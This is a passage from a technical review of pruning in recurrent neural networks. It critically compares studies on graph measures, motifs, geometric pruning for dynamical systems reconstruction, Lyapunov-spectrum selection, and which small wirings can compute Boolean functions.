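| Highest modularity of any division | 0 | 0.22 |

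The cut removed the network's only means of sustaining activity but left its average path length unchanged, because the three routes that disappeared had the same average length as the six that remain. The cut also increased the network's modularity, so higher modularity is not a reliable sign of better-organised function.

### Small worlds, hubs and random graphs

Two descriptions of whole graphs recur in this literature. One is the small-world graph, which has much more clustering than a random graph but a similar average path length. *Using graph concepts to understand the organization of complex systems* gives the values for a random graph of N units with k connections each as about k/N for clustering and ln N/ln k for path length. With 1,000 units and 10 connections each, these are 0.01 and 3. A graph with the same number of units and connections, but with clustering of 0.3 and a path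 length of 3.2, would be a small world.

In a scale-free graph, the fraction of units with degree k falls roughly as a power of k, so most units have few connections and a few units, called hubs, have very many. In a random graph, degrees cluster around their average instead. A pruned network of 100 units has too narrow a range of degrees to establish a power law, so the data usually support at most the claim that the network has hubs.

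Both descriptions depend on a comparison with random graphs, and every other measure should too. The simplest comparison keeps the number of units and connections and places the connections at random. A stricter one also keeps every unit's in-degree and out-degree, for example by repeatedly replacing two connections a→b and c→d with a→d and c→b. The choice of comparison can change the result a great deal. There are 495 ways to place four connections among four units, and 72 of them (15%) contain a loop of three, so such a loop looks fairly unusual at this density. Only four of the 495 graphs have the same degrees as the example. Two of them contain a loop of three and the other two contain a loop of two, so some loop is certain given the degrees. The stricter comparison matters most for networks with hubs, including those that geometric pruning leaves.

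Yadav and Stender (2025), in *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks*, studied recurrent networks without such a comparison. Their networks were reservoirs, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the readout. They started from 50 units at a density of 0.05. At each step, they tested the deletion of each unit in a random quarter of the network and removed the one whose loss did the least harm. The best pruned networks had about 40 units or fewer and made smaller errors than the originals. Density rose to about 0.06, and reciprocity, the fraction of connections that also run in the opposite direction, rose by 6% to 18% depending on the task. They took the rise in reciprocity to suggest more balanced interactions between units. But many of the deleted units were isolated or dead ends, and removing an isolated unit raises the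 density without changing any connection. In a random graph the expected reciprocity equals the density, so a rise in density from 0.05 to 0.06 would by itself raise the expected reciprocity by 20%.

Higher values in their figures for strongly connected components probably indicate a more fragmented network, although they treated them as a sign of cohesion. The unpruned networks scored between 10 and 12, which is about the number of separate components that random graphs of this size and density should have, so the figures are probably counts of components.

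Song (2025), in *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation*, did include a control, which shows how large these effects can be. Orderedness is the share of total absolute weight that runs forward under the best ordering of the units, so a network without loops scores 1. The four-unit example scores 0.75 if all its weights are equal. Song trained small recurrent networks on XOR and kept the larger half of the weights. Orderedness rose by 0.116 on average, compared with 0.039 when the same rule was applied to untrained networks. Deleting half the weights of an untrained network at random raised it by 0.170. A rise in orderedness after pruning is therefore evidence of learned structure only if it exceeds the rise from pruning untrained networks in the same way.

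Some changes in a graph's measures result simply from having fewer connections. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) pruned image classifiers using three importance scores and found that global efficiency fell and modularity rose every time. Efficiency could not have risen, because removing connections can lengthen or break routes but never shorten them. Sparse random graphs also tend to have more modular divisions than dense ones, as in the table above.

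### Motifs in insect-flight controllers

The largest of these studies used feedforward networks. In *Pruning deep neural networks generates a sparse, bio-inspired nonlinear controller*, Zahn, Bustamante and colleagues (2022) trained 1,320 networks to find the forces that would take a simulated hawkmoth from one state of motion to another. Each network had ten inputs, four hidden layers and seven outputs. The team alternated magnitude pruning with retraining and looked for the sparsest version of each network with an error below 0.001, close to that of the unpruned networks. For 858 of the networks, that version had lost 93% of its connections. Only five networks stayed below the error threshold with 95% of their connections removed.

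All 858 networks had lost every connection from one input, the initial rotation speed of the head and thorax. A retrained network can therefore meet the standard without this input. Zahn and colleagues went further and concluded that it has no effect on the network's output. Each layer had kept 7% of its connections, and the two largest layers had kept exactly 11,199 in every network. This exact match probably comes from the pruning software rather than the task.

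In a follow-up, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, counted motifs in 350 such networks at sparsities up to 98%. They compared each network with 1,000 random ones that had the same number of units and connections in each layer, and calculated

z = (count in the trained network − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

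At 98% sparsity, every motif was on average about 10 or more standard deviations from the random level. Chains were rarer than expected by chance, and all other motifs were more common, including those in which several connections converge on one unit or diverge from one. The 350 networks had similar motif profiles even though they started from different random weights.

The random networks did not match the degrees of individual units, though, and in a layered network this explains much of the result. A unit with k inputs always contributes k(k − 1)/2 converging pairs. Four connections form two converging pairs if they are split evenly between two units, but six if they all arrive at one unit. The number of two-step chains through a unit is its in-degree times its out-degree. Random graphs with the same degrees would therefore have exactly the same counts of these patterns. The high scores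 show that pruning left connections very unevenly spread over the units, but they give no information about which units connect to which. More complex patterns, such as two units that both feed the same two targets, could give that information, but only if the comparison holds the degrees fixed.

The study also covers only one task, one architecture and one pruning rule. Determining whether the common profile reflects flight control or magnitude pruning would require networks trained on another task or pruned in another way. Zahn and colleagues propose comparing the profile with the result of random pruning.

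### Recovering the structure of a known task

A wiring diagram is easier to judge when the correct structure is known in advance. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, built tasks out of simpler functions and tested whether pruned feedforward networks would reveal those functions. In one task, two outputs depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and the other two only on inputs 3 and 4. After ordinary training, networks with two or three hidden layers solved the task perfectly but kept strong routes from every input to every output.

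Patil and colleagues then pruned the networks in two stages, retraining after each cut. They first removed the hidden units expected to change the loss least when silenced, and then removed the weakest connections. Whenever accuracy fell below that of the original network, they went back a step and halved the size of the cut, until they were removing single units or single connections. The order mattered, because removing only connections usually revealed a bottleneck of two units that the task reused, but failed to reveal one of three units with dense incoming connections.

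The method finds modules by grouping the units in each layer according to which later units they can reach, using a form of modularity to choose the number of groups. It then merges groups in neighbouring layers that share most of their connections. Each task had 36 trials, covering three widths, three depths and four random starts. On a task that required naming two handwritten digits shown side by side, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 trials. It also did well on the logical tasks when the network had more layers than the task had levels. It did worse with shallow networks and when the parts of a task shared inputs. In a harder digit task, it usually put the middle layers into a single module even when it separated the outer layers correctly.

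The method successfully recovers the structure of the task. But the deeper networks had no such separation until pruning and retraining created it, so the modules do not describe how the original networks solved the problem. None of the networks was recurrent, and the grouping step relies on layers, which a recurrent network doesn't have.

### Telling two tasks apart from the wiring

In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021) trained and pruned recurrent networks. Each network had 1,800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory units and began fully connected. Four networks learned to recognise seven natural textures from a strip of 100 pixels, and four learned to produce one of two stored sequences on cue. Whenever performance stopped improving, Klinger and colleagues removed the weakest 10% of the connections and resumed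 training. Performance began to fall only after they had removed more than 99.6% of the connections.

They described each network with six numbers. Four measured reciprocity within and between the excitatory and inhibitory units, relative to a random graph of the same density. The fifth measured how common five-unit loops were among the excitatory units, and the sixth was the correlation between in-degree and out-degree. The same six numbers had correctly identified seven models of cortical wiring, but those models followed different explicit wiring rules, while the trained networks differed only in what they had learned.

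With 24% of the connections left, a density similar to that of mouse cortex, the six numbers did not differ significantly between the tasks. The separability index d′, which is 0 when two groups cannot be told apart, was only 0.495. At densities well below 11%, the networks fell into two clusters by task, and d′ rose to 1.45. When Klinger and colleagues ignored the weaker half of each 24% network's connections, the networks also differed clearly between the tasks. Relative reciprocity among excitatory units averaged 3.6 for textures and 7.8 for sequences, and the measure of loops averaged 22 and 118. From these wirings they could predict with 85% accuracy whether two networks had learned the same task, compared with 57% (16 of the 28 pairs) for always guessing "different".

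Ignoring half the connections of a network with 24% density leaves a density of 12%, so both analyses may be picking out the same core of strong connections, which the weaker ones hide. The study therefore gives some reason to think that heavy pruning can reveal wiring related to the task, but it used only eight networks. The reported p-value of 0.011 is what the approximate test gives when all four networks on one task score above all four on the other. An exact calculation gives 0.029, which would not be significant after correcting for testing six measures. Two tasks are also too few to link a particular pattern, such as many loops, to a particular computation, such as producing a sequence.

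Selecting strong connections also assumes that strength reflects importance. That is a reasonable guess after magnitude pruning and retraining, but it would fail after noise-prune, where the strongest remaining connections can be the most redundant.

### Sign, strength and nonlinearity

The six numbers used by Klinger and colleagues treat excitatory and inhibitory units separately. Most graph measures ignore even that, and two units are enough to show what this costs. Let each unit connect only to the other, and let each move a tenth of the way towards its new value at every step:

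x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + 0.1 tanh(w x₂(t))
x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t) + 0.1 tanh(w x₁(t))

With w = 2, the units excite each other. If a brief input leaves them at 0.5 and 0.2, both settle near 0.96 and stay there. If it leaves them at −0.5 and −0.2, both settle near −0.96. The pair therefore stores the sign of the combined input. With w = −2, the units inhibit each other. From 0.5 and 0.2, the first settles near 0.96 and drives the second to about −0.96. From 0.2 and 0.5, these final values are reversed, so the pair stores which unit received more input. Both networks have the same mask, with one two-unit loop, one strongly connected component, and identical degrees, path lengths and modularity.

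The strength of the connections matters as much as their sign. With w = 0.5 or −0.5, all activity fades to zero and the pair stores no memory. The nonlinearity matters too. If w = 2 and the tanh is removed, activity that starts at 0.5 and 0.2 grows by about 10% a step without limit. Senthil and Chaudhuri point out that a linear network's timescales and oscillation frequencies follow from the eigenvalues of the matrix that governs its dynamics, and that these eigenvalues depend on the signed weights as well as the wiring. In a nonlinear network, even the full weight matrix is not enough, because the effect of a connection also depends on how close its target is to saturation.

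Some of this information is easy to add back. A loop of three units can have four distinct arrangements of excitatory and inhibitory connections, so a motif count could list them separately, and weighted versions of clustering and modularity exist. But these measures only summarize the wiring, and two networks with the same values on all of them can behave differently. Graph measures are more useful for comparing many pruned networks, or for choosing which loop or hub to examine, than for working out what any one network computes.

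## Pruning by effect on long-run dynamics

The most direct way to test whether a connection matters to a recurrent network's dynamics is to delete it, run the network for a long time and see how much its attractor has changed. In *Optimal Recurrent Network Topologies for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Hemmer, Brenner and colleagues (2024) developed a pruning method based on this test, called geometric pruning, and looked for patterns in the connections that remained. They applied it to networks whose whole task is to imitate the long-run behaviour of physical and biological systems.

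### Why prediction error is a poor test

In dynamical systems reconstruction, a network learns from recordings of a system and then runs on its own. It should visit the same states as often as the system does and fluctuate at the same frequencies. It does not have to predict the exact state far ahead, because no model can do that for a chaotic system. In Lorenz-63, a set of three equations for atmospheric convection, small errors grow by a factor of e in about 1.1 time units, so an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the system's attractor after about 15 time units, or 1,500 steps of the size that Hemmer and colleagues used.

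Beyond that horizon, the worse model can have the lower prediction error. Suppose the recorded variable has a variance of 1. Once the state of a perfect copy of the system has diverged from the true state, its outputs are nearly independent of the true values, so its mean squared error is about 2. A useless model that always outputs the average has an error of only 1.

Testing over a short horizon does not solve the problem, as Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) showed in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*. Their model, DynaBase, stores a stretch of recorded data. At each step it finds the stored point c nearest to its current state z(t) and, in its simplest form, moves to

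z(t+1) = c⁺ + α (z(t) − c)

where c⁺ is the stored point that came right after c. With α = 0, the model copies the recording and ends up repeating part of it forever. Two states that share a nearest point move apart by a factor of α at each step, so chaos requires α above 1. On 54 chaotic systems, minimising the one-step prediction error mostly gave values below 1, which rule out chaos. Fitting the shape of the attractor instead gave a median of about 1.01. The rate at which small differences grow in the model then correlated with the true rate at 0.90, compared with 0.18 after the one-step fit. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their prediction error over ten steps.

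### How geometric pruning works

The 2024 study mainly used a piecewise-linear recurrent network:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + (M ⊙ W) ReLU(z(t) − z̄(t)) + h

ReLU is the rectified-linear function, which sets negative values to zero. The diagonal matrix A gives each unit a linear connection to itself, W holds the other recurrent weights, M is the mask and h is the bias. Before applying ReLU, the network subtracts z̄(t), the average activity of all its units. The first few units serve as the output. For Lorenz-63, three of the 50 units carry the system's three variables and the other 47 are hidden. Pruning affects only W, so every unit keeps its self-connection in A.

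During training on Lorenz-63, observed values replace the output units' activities every 16 steps, which stops errors from building up. In tests, the network runs without these replacements.

To compare attractors, Hemmer and colleagues divided the state space into small boxes, 27,000 of them for a system with three variables. They counted how often the true system and the network visited each box, and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence

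D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fraction of time that the true system spends in box i and qᵢ is the fraction for the network. D is zero when the two distributions match. The importance score of a connection is the absolute change in D when that connection alone is deleted.

Suppose there are only two boxes, one for each wing of the butterfly, and both the true system and the network spend half their time in each. If deleting one connection shifts the network's split to 60% and 40%, D rises from 0 to 0.02. If deleting a different connection instead leaves the network in one wing 95% of the time, D rises to 0.83. The second connection gets a score about 40 times as high.

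The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Train the network from its starting weights.
2. Score every remaining connection.
3. Remove a fixed percentage of connections, those with the lowest scores.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values.

The reset comes from Frankle and Carbin's lottery-ticket experiments. Because of it, each pruned network learns the system from the start with only the connections in its mask.

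Because the score uses the absolute change, a connection gets a high score and is kept even if removing it would greatly improve the reconstruction. D also ignores the order in which the network visits the boxes, so a network can match the attractor's shape while moving around it with the wrong timing. Hemmer and colleagues therefore also compared the power spectra of the true and generated signals, which show how strongly each frequency is present.

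The method takes a lot of computation, because every round requires a long simulation for each entry in W, and a 50-unit network has 2,500 entries. Removing many connections at once based on separate scores also assumes that their effects add up. When the team deleted pairs of connections, the joint effect was close to the sum of the separate effects.

### How much could go

The benchmarks were the chaotic Lorenz-63 system, with low and high noise; the Rössler system, which is also chaotic; a five-variable version of Lorenz-96, a larger system related to Lorenz-63; a model neuron that fires bursts of fast spikes on top of a slow oscillation; and human electrocardiograms. For some of these, about 5% of the weights were enough for a good reconstruction. In a 50-unit network, that is 125 connections, or 2.5 per unit.

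Geometric pruning beat random pruning significantly in all ten statistical comparisons, which covered both attractor shape and power spectra. Magnitude pruning differed significantly from random pruning in only five, and in one of those random pruning was better. The weights that mattered most to the attractor were hardly larger than those that mattered least. Geometric pruning kept its advantage in smaller networks, ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs. In the LSTMs, it removed the recurrent connections to the input, forget and output gates and kept those that write new content into the memory cell.

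The comparison of attractor shapes favours geometric pruning somewhat, because D was both the pruning criterion and the test. But geometric pruning also did better on power spectra and 20-step prediction errors, which were not used in the pruning. Hemmer and colleagues also discarded training runs that failed numerically. These were much more common with random and magnitude pruning, so the true gap may be larger than the reported one.

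Magnitude pruning looked much better on cognitive tasks, where Senthil and Chaudhuri found that it far outperformed random pruning. But they did not retrain their networks, and retraining after every pruning step can help randomly pruned networks recover. Even without retraining, scaling up the surviving weights closed most of the gap, so weight size may have been less informative on those tasks than it first seemed.

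Cognitive tasks and reconstruction also have different standards of success. A network can respond correctly in a cognitive task even if its dynamics are somewhat distorted, but a reconstruction has to match how often the system visits each part of its attractor. Small changes can ruin that match, as when lowering α from 1.01 to 0.99 in DynaBase abolishes chaos. Running both kinds of task with the same retraining schedule would show how much each difference contributes.

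### The same mask with new weights

Frankle and Carbin's pruned image classifiers depended on their original starting weights. Hemmer and colleagues tested whether this held for reconstruction by keeping the masks from geometric pruning, drawing new starting weights from the same distribution and training again. Neither the attractors nor the power spectra became noticeably worse.

One reason may be that the original starting weights contained little information to lose. They had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so before training the units barely influenced one another through W. Image classifiers usually start with larger weights, which may already make some solutions more likely than others.

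Hemmer and colleagues' conclusion that wiring matters more than weights holds only for the starting weights. The trained weights still determine what the network does, since the same loop can store a bit, oscillate or let activity fade depending on its weights. The experiment shows that the masks make these systems easier to learn from many starting weights. It leaves open whether networks that share a mask end up with similar trained weights or solve the problem in similar ways.

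### Hubs at the output

Geometric pruning to 92.4% sparsity leaves a 50-unit network with 190 connections. On average across the benchmark systems, these networks had a few hubs, mostly output units with many incoming connections. Paths between units were about as short as in a random graph, and the networks were more clustered than a random graph.

The scoring rule may explain where the hubs are. The score depends only on the output, and a connection into an output unit changes the output at the next step, while a connection between hidden units can affect it only through other units. Yadav and Stender saw a similar bias when they pruned reservoirs according to prediction error. About half the units in their original networks fed the readout, and in the pruned networks more than half did on every task. The share of units that received input did not change. But clustering stayed roughly constant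 in their main experiment, so pruning for performance does not always produce high clustering.

The hubs may account for some of the clustering in the geometrically pruned networks. If two hubs are connected to each other, every unit that connects to both completes a triangle. Comparing these networks with random graphs that have the same in-degrees and out-degrees would show whether they are more clustered than their degrees alone would produce.

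The mask also leaves out some of the influence between units. Each surviving connection transmits its source's activity minus the average activity of the whole network. In a 50-unit network, each unit contributes a fiftieth of that average, so it can weakly affect units to which it has no path in the mask. The measured path lengths don't account for this influence through the average.

### Building the wiring without pruning

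If the general pattern of the wiring is what helps, it should be possible to generate that pattern directly and skip the computationally demanding pruning. Hemmer and colleagues wrote an algorithm called GeoHub to do this. It first connects all the output units to one another, then adds the hidden units. In a first pass, it connects every unit to randomly chosen targets, favoring units that already receive many connections, with an extra preference for output units. In a second pass, it gives every unit incoming connections from sources chosen according to their total number of connections, plus a constant that makes the probabilities more even. The resulting network has strong hubs for incoming connections and weaker ones for outgoing connections.

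They then trained networks with GeoHub masks and with three standard kinds of random graph on Lorenz-63, the bursting neuron and the electrocardiograms.

| Graph | How it is built | Reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|
| GeoHub | Hubs favoured, especially at output units | Best |
| Barabási-Albert | New units prefer well-connected ones, which creates hubs | Close second |
| Erdős-Rényi | Connections placed uniformly at random | Third |
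| Watts-Strogatz | A ring of local connections, some of them rewired at random, which gives a small world | Worst |

Sparse GeoHub networks performed about as well as fully connected ones. On Lorenz-63, with about 300 parameters per network, they also reached a reasonable reconstruction in fewer epochs than networks built on the other sparse graphs.

The ranking suggests that hubs account for most of the benefit. Watts-Strogatz graphs, which have high clustering and short paths but no strong hubs, did worse than purely random graphs. It is less clear whether hubs help anywhere in the network or only at the output. Training networks with randomly renumbered GeoHub masks would test this, because renumbering the units moves the hubs away from the output without changing any graph measure. The test also favored GeoHub, because its design came from networks pruned on the same systems.

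Different wiring can help on other tasks. Khona and colleagues fixed the wiring before training by placing units on a two-dimensional grid and allowing connections only up to a distance d. In a 25-by-25 grid with d = 2, each unit receives at most 13 connections, including one from itself, which is about 2% of those possible. These networks have no hubs, because all units away from the edges have the same number of neighbours. Their paths are also longer than those of random graphs. Even so, they learned the older set of 20 cognitive tasks faster than dense networks with the same number of units or the same number of parameters, and reached at least the same final accuracy.

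Networks with d = 0, in which every unit connects only to itself, also learned these tasks faster than dense networks of the same size, so the benefit on this set cannot depend on a particular pattern of connections between units. On the Mod-Cog tasks, which need connections between units, sparse local networks again learned faster than dense ones. Because the comparison is with dense networks, the gain may come from sparsity in general, with local wiring contributing little.

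### Comparing Lyapunov spectra

Another way to judge a pruned network is to compare its stability with that of a dense network. A network with n state variables has n Lyapunov exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. Each exponent is the average rate at which a small disturbance in one direction grows or shrinks. To compute them, one follows n small disturbances at right angles to one another, applies the network's local linear approximation to them at each step, makes them perpendicular again and records how much each has stretched. If rᵢ(t) is the stretching factor of disturbance i at step t, then

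λᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ ln rᵢ(t)

If the largest exponent is positive and the activity stays bounded, the network is chaotic. The bit-storing unit x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) has only one exponent, which is about −1.8 at each of its two stable states, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

Zheng and Shlizerman (2025), in *Hyperpruning*, used these spectra to choose between pruning settings for recurrent language models. Their networks start sparse and keep replacing weak connections with new ones during training. The settings include how to distribute the initial connections, which connections to drop during training and how many. Early training loss is an unreliable guide to the best setting. In one example, the network that ended up better had the higher loss for more than 60 passes through the data.

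Their method trains a group of candidates for a few passes, computes each one's Lyapunov spectrum and reduces the spectra to two dimensions. It keeps the half closest to a trained dense network, adds new candidates similar to the survivors and repeats. It then trains the remaining candidates in full. With 67% of the weights absent, the chosen LSTM reached a perplexity of 69.9 (lower is better), compared with 71.7 for the best earlier sparse method and 72.4 for the dense network. The search took about 15 hours, compared with 150 for a search that trained every candidate fully. Among the same 24 settings, selecting by spectrum gave a perplexity of 70.8 and selecting by early loss gave 72.5.

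The result depends on the distance measure. The ordinary distance between full spectra, without reducing them to two dimensions, gave 72.6, no better than early loss. The selected networks were also never part of the trained dense network, so their success is weak evidence of which of its connections mattered.

Even networks with identical Lyapunov spectra can compute different things. The mutually exciting and mutually inhibiting pairs of units from the previous section store different information about their input, but both pairs have exponents of about −0.087 and −0.124 in their stored states. A Lyapunov spectrum measures only how fast disturbances fade or grow, not what the states represent.

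In *Rethinking Reservoir Pruning*, Laudari and Adhikari (2026) also based a score on how disturbances spread, but used it to choose which reservoir units to keep. They measured how much each step of a long run stretched disturbances, averaged over the steps, and kept the units that contributed most to the directions of strongest stretching. Each step counts separately, so a disturbance that grows in one step and vanishes in the next can still raise a unit's score.

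The experiments cut reservoirs from 1,000 units to 800 and refitted the readout. On four real-world series, pruning by the score gave a 20-step prediction error less than 1% lower than random pruning did. On a synthetic chaotic series, the error was 11% lower, but random pruning did equally well after the surviving weights were rescaled. For temperature and wind, both methods had larger errors than always predicting the average. The experiments therefore give little evidence that the score finds the important units, and they did not test whether the pruned reservoirs kept the right attractor.

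### From wiring to mechanism

Geometric pruning shows that wiring affects how well a sparse network learns a dynamical system, but the graph measures do not explain how the trained network works. GeoHub uses the same procedure for Lorenz-63, a bursting neuron and a heartbeat, so hubs and short paths cannot explain why one network reproduces the two-winged Lorenz attractor and another produces spikes. An explanation would have to identify what differs between the networks, such as which units switch on when the state crosses from one wing to the other, and what the network does on each side. Hemmer and colleagues leave open why wiring matters so much in this setting and whether the best wiring is similar across systems.

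Two follow-ups from 2026 produce models that are easier to interpret, though not by removing connections. One of these models, DynaBase, is the last in a series of simplifications of DynaMix, a network with about 10,000 parameters that continues a recording of a system it has not seen before. Durstewitz's group replaced DynaMix's nonlinear parts with linear ones, and its weighted comparison with all the stored data with a search for the nearest point. The final rule performs about as well as the much larger models, and it makes clear why α = 0 gives copying and α just above 1 gives chaos. However, much of the information about the system is now in the stored recording, and similar performance does not prove that DynaMix uses the same rule internally.

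*From Redundancy to Minimality* (Tamura and Tanaka, 2026) reduces the number of nonlinear units. Only some units in its networks use ReLU, and the rest are linear. Each combination of active and inactive ReLU units defines a region of state space within which the network is exactly linear. One can therefore calculate any fixed point in a region and draw a graph of how the network moves between regions. Each node in this graph stands for a kind of behaviour, whereas a node in a pruning mask stands for a unit.

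Making one ReLU unit linear removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side. Tamura and Tanaka try different sequences of these mergers and reject any that would combine two regions with separate fixed points. They then retrain the reduced network, starting from the larger network's weights and gradually making the selected ReLU units linear.

Their rule also gives a lower limit on network size. A linear region normally has at most one fixed point, so a network that reproduces Q fixed points needs at least Q regions. P ReLU units can create at most 2^P regions, so P must be at least log₂ Q, rounded up. The bit-storing unit has three fixed points (the two stored values and an unstable one at zero), so a network of this kind would need at least three regions and two ReLU units to reproduce them all. For a version of the chaotic Chua system with five fixed points, the minimums are five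 regions and three ReLU units.

Tamura and Tanaka started from networks with ten ReLU units and often found reductions that met both limits. Retraining the reduced networks produced working minimal models much more often than training small networks directly, which in some cases rarely succeeded. A network that meets the limit provably has the fewest regions possible for its fixed points, which is a stronger guarantee than pruning one connection at a time can give. But the network can still have all its connections, so a small graph of regions does not imply sparse wiring.

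## What a given wiring can and cannot compute

A mask limits what a network can do, whatever its weights. For example, a network without a loop cannot hold a bit indefinitely. Researchers have studied how much more the wiring determines in two ways. One is to train every possible small wiring on every possible small task and see which succeed. The other is to restrict the weights so severely that the graph determines them, then prove theorems about the dynamics.

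### Every small wiring, every small function

Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, took the first approach. They trained every wiring of three units on every Boolean function of three bits, and did the same for four units and four bits. A Boolean function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every pattern of input bits. Three bits have eight patterns and therefore 2⁸ = 256 functions, and four bits have 65,536. Without self-connections, three units can be wired in 64 ways and four in 4,096, so the four-unit case had about 268 million pairs of wiring and function.

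The input bits set the starting activities, one bit per unit. The network then updates three times:

xⱼ(t+1) = σ(Σᵢ≠ⱼ wⱼᵢ xᵢ(t) + bⱼ)

where σ squashes its input to a value between 0 and 1. A readout forms a weighted sum of the final activities and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Training could change the weights, biases and readout but could not add connections. Each pair had ten random starts of up to 500 passes through all the input patterns, so the test concerned what a wiring can represent and not how well it generalises. A wiring passed if at least one of the ten runs got every pattern right.

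A wiring's Utility is the fraction of all functions that it computes perfectly. Among three-unit wirings, a small group solved many functions and the rest solved almost none. Scores for four-unit wirings were more graded. Most of these wirings still solved few functions, but most got a high share of the patterns right on the majority of functions. Denser wirings generally did better, with many exceptions. Wirings with more loops of two or three units scored higher, and those containing a sink, a unit that sends no connections, scored lower.

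Talpir and Schneidman also looked for Minimal Solvers. A wiring is a Minimal Solver for a function if it can compute the function and no wiring made by removing some of its connections can. Some wirings with high Utility were Minimal Solvers for almost no functions, because sparser versions of them could compute the same functions. A few were Minimal Solvers for nearly every function they computed, and these contained loops of two or three neurons.

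This is a stronger property than irreducibility in an ordinary pruned network, because every candidate is retrained. If a sparse wiring can compute a function, every wiring that contains it can too, with the extra weights set to zero. Removing connections one at a time therefore cannot stop while the wiring still contains a smaller solution, although this did happen in the toy circuit of six components.

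Talpir and Schneidman predicted a wiring's Utility well from simple counts of its connections and motifs. They trained a small feedforward network on half of the four-unit wirings and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The number of connections alone gave poor predictions, while a full count of three-unit motifs gave nearly perfect ones. Three numbers (connections, loops of two and loops of three) gave most of the full count's accuracy. But Utility measures how many functions a wiring can compute, not which ones. Someone who has pruned a network down to four units already knows one function it computes, and a high predicted Utility does not help to explain how the network computes it.

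### Why loops help in this test

Much of the benefit of loops follows from the update rule, without any training. The readout uses only the activities after the third update. Each update overwrites a unit's activity using the activities of other units, so an input bit is lost unless its unit passes it on. An input can affect the output only if a route of exactly three connections starts at its unit. The route may visit a unit more than once.

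A sink sends no connections, so its input bit is lost at the first update. A four-unit wiring with a sink can compute at most the 256 functions that don't depend on that bit, or 0.4% of all 65,536. Every loop-free wiring has a sink, because if every unit sent a connection, following the connections forward would eventually lead back to a unit already visited. Nearly 99% of the functions (64,594) depend on all four bits, so no loop-free wiring can compute them, however long it is trained. With three units, the longest route in a loop-free wiring has two connections, so the 25 loop-free wirings can compute only the two constant functions.

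In the loop 1→2→3→1, each bit returns to its own unit after three updates without being combined with another bit. The readout can then compare a weighted sum of the three bits with a threshold, which is enough to compute 104 of the 256 functions, including AND, OR and majority vote, but not XOR. The loop is a Minimal Solver for the AND of all three bits, since removing any connection creates a sink. Another Minimal Solver for AND connects units 1 and 2 in both directions and unit 3 to unit 1.

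With four units and four connections, two separate loops of two and a single loop of four both preserve all the bits. Both wirings can compute the same 1,882 functions, so short loops have no advantage at this density. They may matter more in denser wirings, where bits have to be combined as well as kept. The success of the three simple counts suggests that loops of four add little information once the shorter loops are known.

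Talpir and Schneidman suggest that loops act as short-term memory. The argument above supports this, but it also implies that the result depends on the set-up, in which the input appears once and units cannot connect to themselves. In a supplementary test on three-unit networks, allowing self-connections noticeably raised performance, as expected if the difficulty is keeping the input until the third update. Loop-free wirings would also do better if the input stayed on throughout.

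### Larger networks and added interneurons

Fully connected networks of up to four units learned essentially every function. With five units they learned only a small fraction of a random sample, and with six or more they almost always failed. Average accuracy also fell sharply. Talpir and Schneidman point to a classical result that most Boolean functions need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of bits. A fully connected network of N units has N² + N + 1 adjustable parameters, including the readout, and a function of N bits has 2^N outputs to get right. By this rough count, the outputs first outnumber the parameters at five units, where learning began to fail. Four units give 21 parameters for 16 outputs, five give 31 for 32, and ten give 111 for 1,024.

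They then kept ten input units and added interneurons, which take part in the updates but receive no input bit. Accuracy on random ten-bit functions rose quickly as they added more interneurons, even in sparse random networks that had been useless without them. Some of this improvement must come from having more weights to adjust. A network of 100 units with 5% of the possible connections has 495 weights, compared with 90 in a fully connected network of ten units.

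To test whether loops also contributed, Talpir and Schneidman compared several kinds of network with the same number of units and density, so the number of weights could not explain the differences.

| Wiring | How it differs from a random graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | All connections run forward in one ordering of the units | Poor at every size and density |
| Loop-free, inputs spread widely | Pruning spares the input units' connections for as long as possible | Better, but below random graphs over much of the range |
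| High reachability | No loops of three; rewired so that more units can reach one another within three steps | Poor, often below the loop-free networks |
| Enriched | Extra loops of three | Above random graphs, most clearly when sparse |

The high-reachability networks, which were meant to show that loops do more than spread information, are a weaker control than they appear. The procedure removes only loops of three connections, so loops of two and of four or more can remain, although Talpir and Schneidman describe these networks as acyclic in their discussion. It also counts routes of up to three connections, whereas an input needs a route of exactly three to influence the final state. The high-reachability networks often did worse than loop-free networks, which have no loops of three either, so the rewiring must have changed something else that affects performance.

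The enriched networks provide better evidence. They significantly outperformed random graphs except in large, dense networks (80 units or more at densities of 0.15 or above), where random graphs already contain many loops of three. But building a network out of loops also gives more units an outgoing connection. In a random graph of 20 units at a density of 0.05, each input unit has a 38% chance of having no outgoing connections, so its bit is lost. Comparing enriched networks with random graphs that have the same in-degrees and out-degrees would show how much of the gain comes from the loops.

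### What a failure to train means

A success in the catalogue proves that a wiring can compute a function, because the trained weights are an example. A failure does not prove that it can't, since all ten starts may miss a solution that exists. This particularly affects the Minimal Solvers, because a missed solution on a sparse wiring can make a denser wiring that contains it look minimal when it is not.

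Talpir and Schneidman tried between 1 and 20 updates on the three-unit networks, and Utility was highest with three to five. They suspect that Utility declines at longer run times partly because training through many steps is difficult. The loop of three can in principle compute the same 104 functions after 20 updates as after three, so any drop in its score would be due to training rather than wiring.

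Their networks also learned each function from scratch on a fixed wiring, whereas pruning starts from a larger trained network, and the two methods can give different results. Castellano and colleagues pruned networks to sizes below those at which training succeeded, and Tamura and Tanaka found minimal models far more often by reducing larger ones. Pruning could therefore still produce a wiring that fails in the catalogue. Pruning the fully connected four-unit networks for each function and comparing the results with the Minimal Solvers would show how often this happens.

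### Networks whose weights come from the graph

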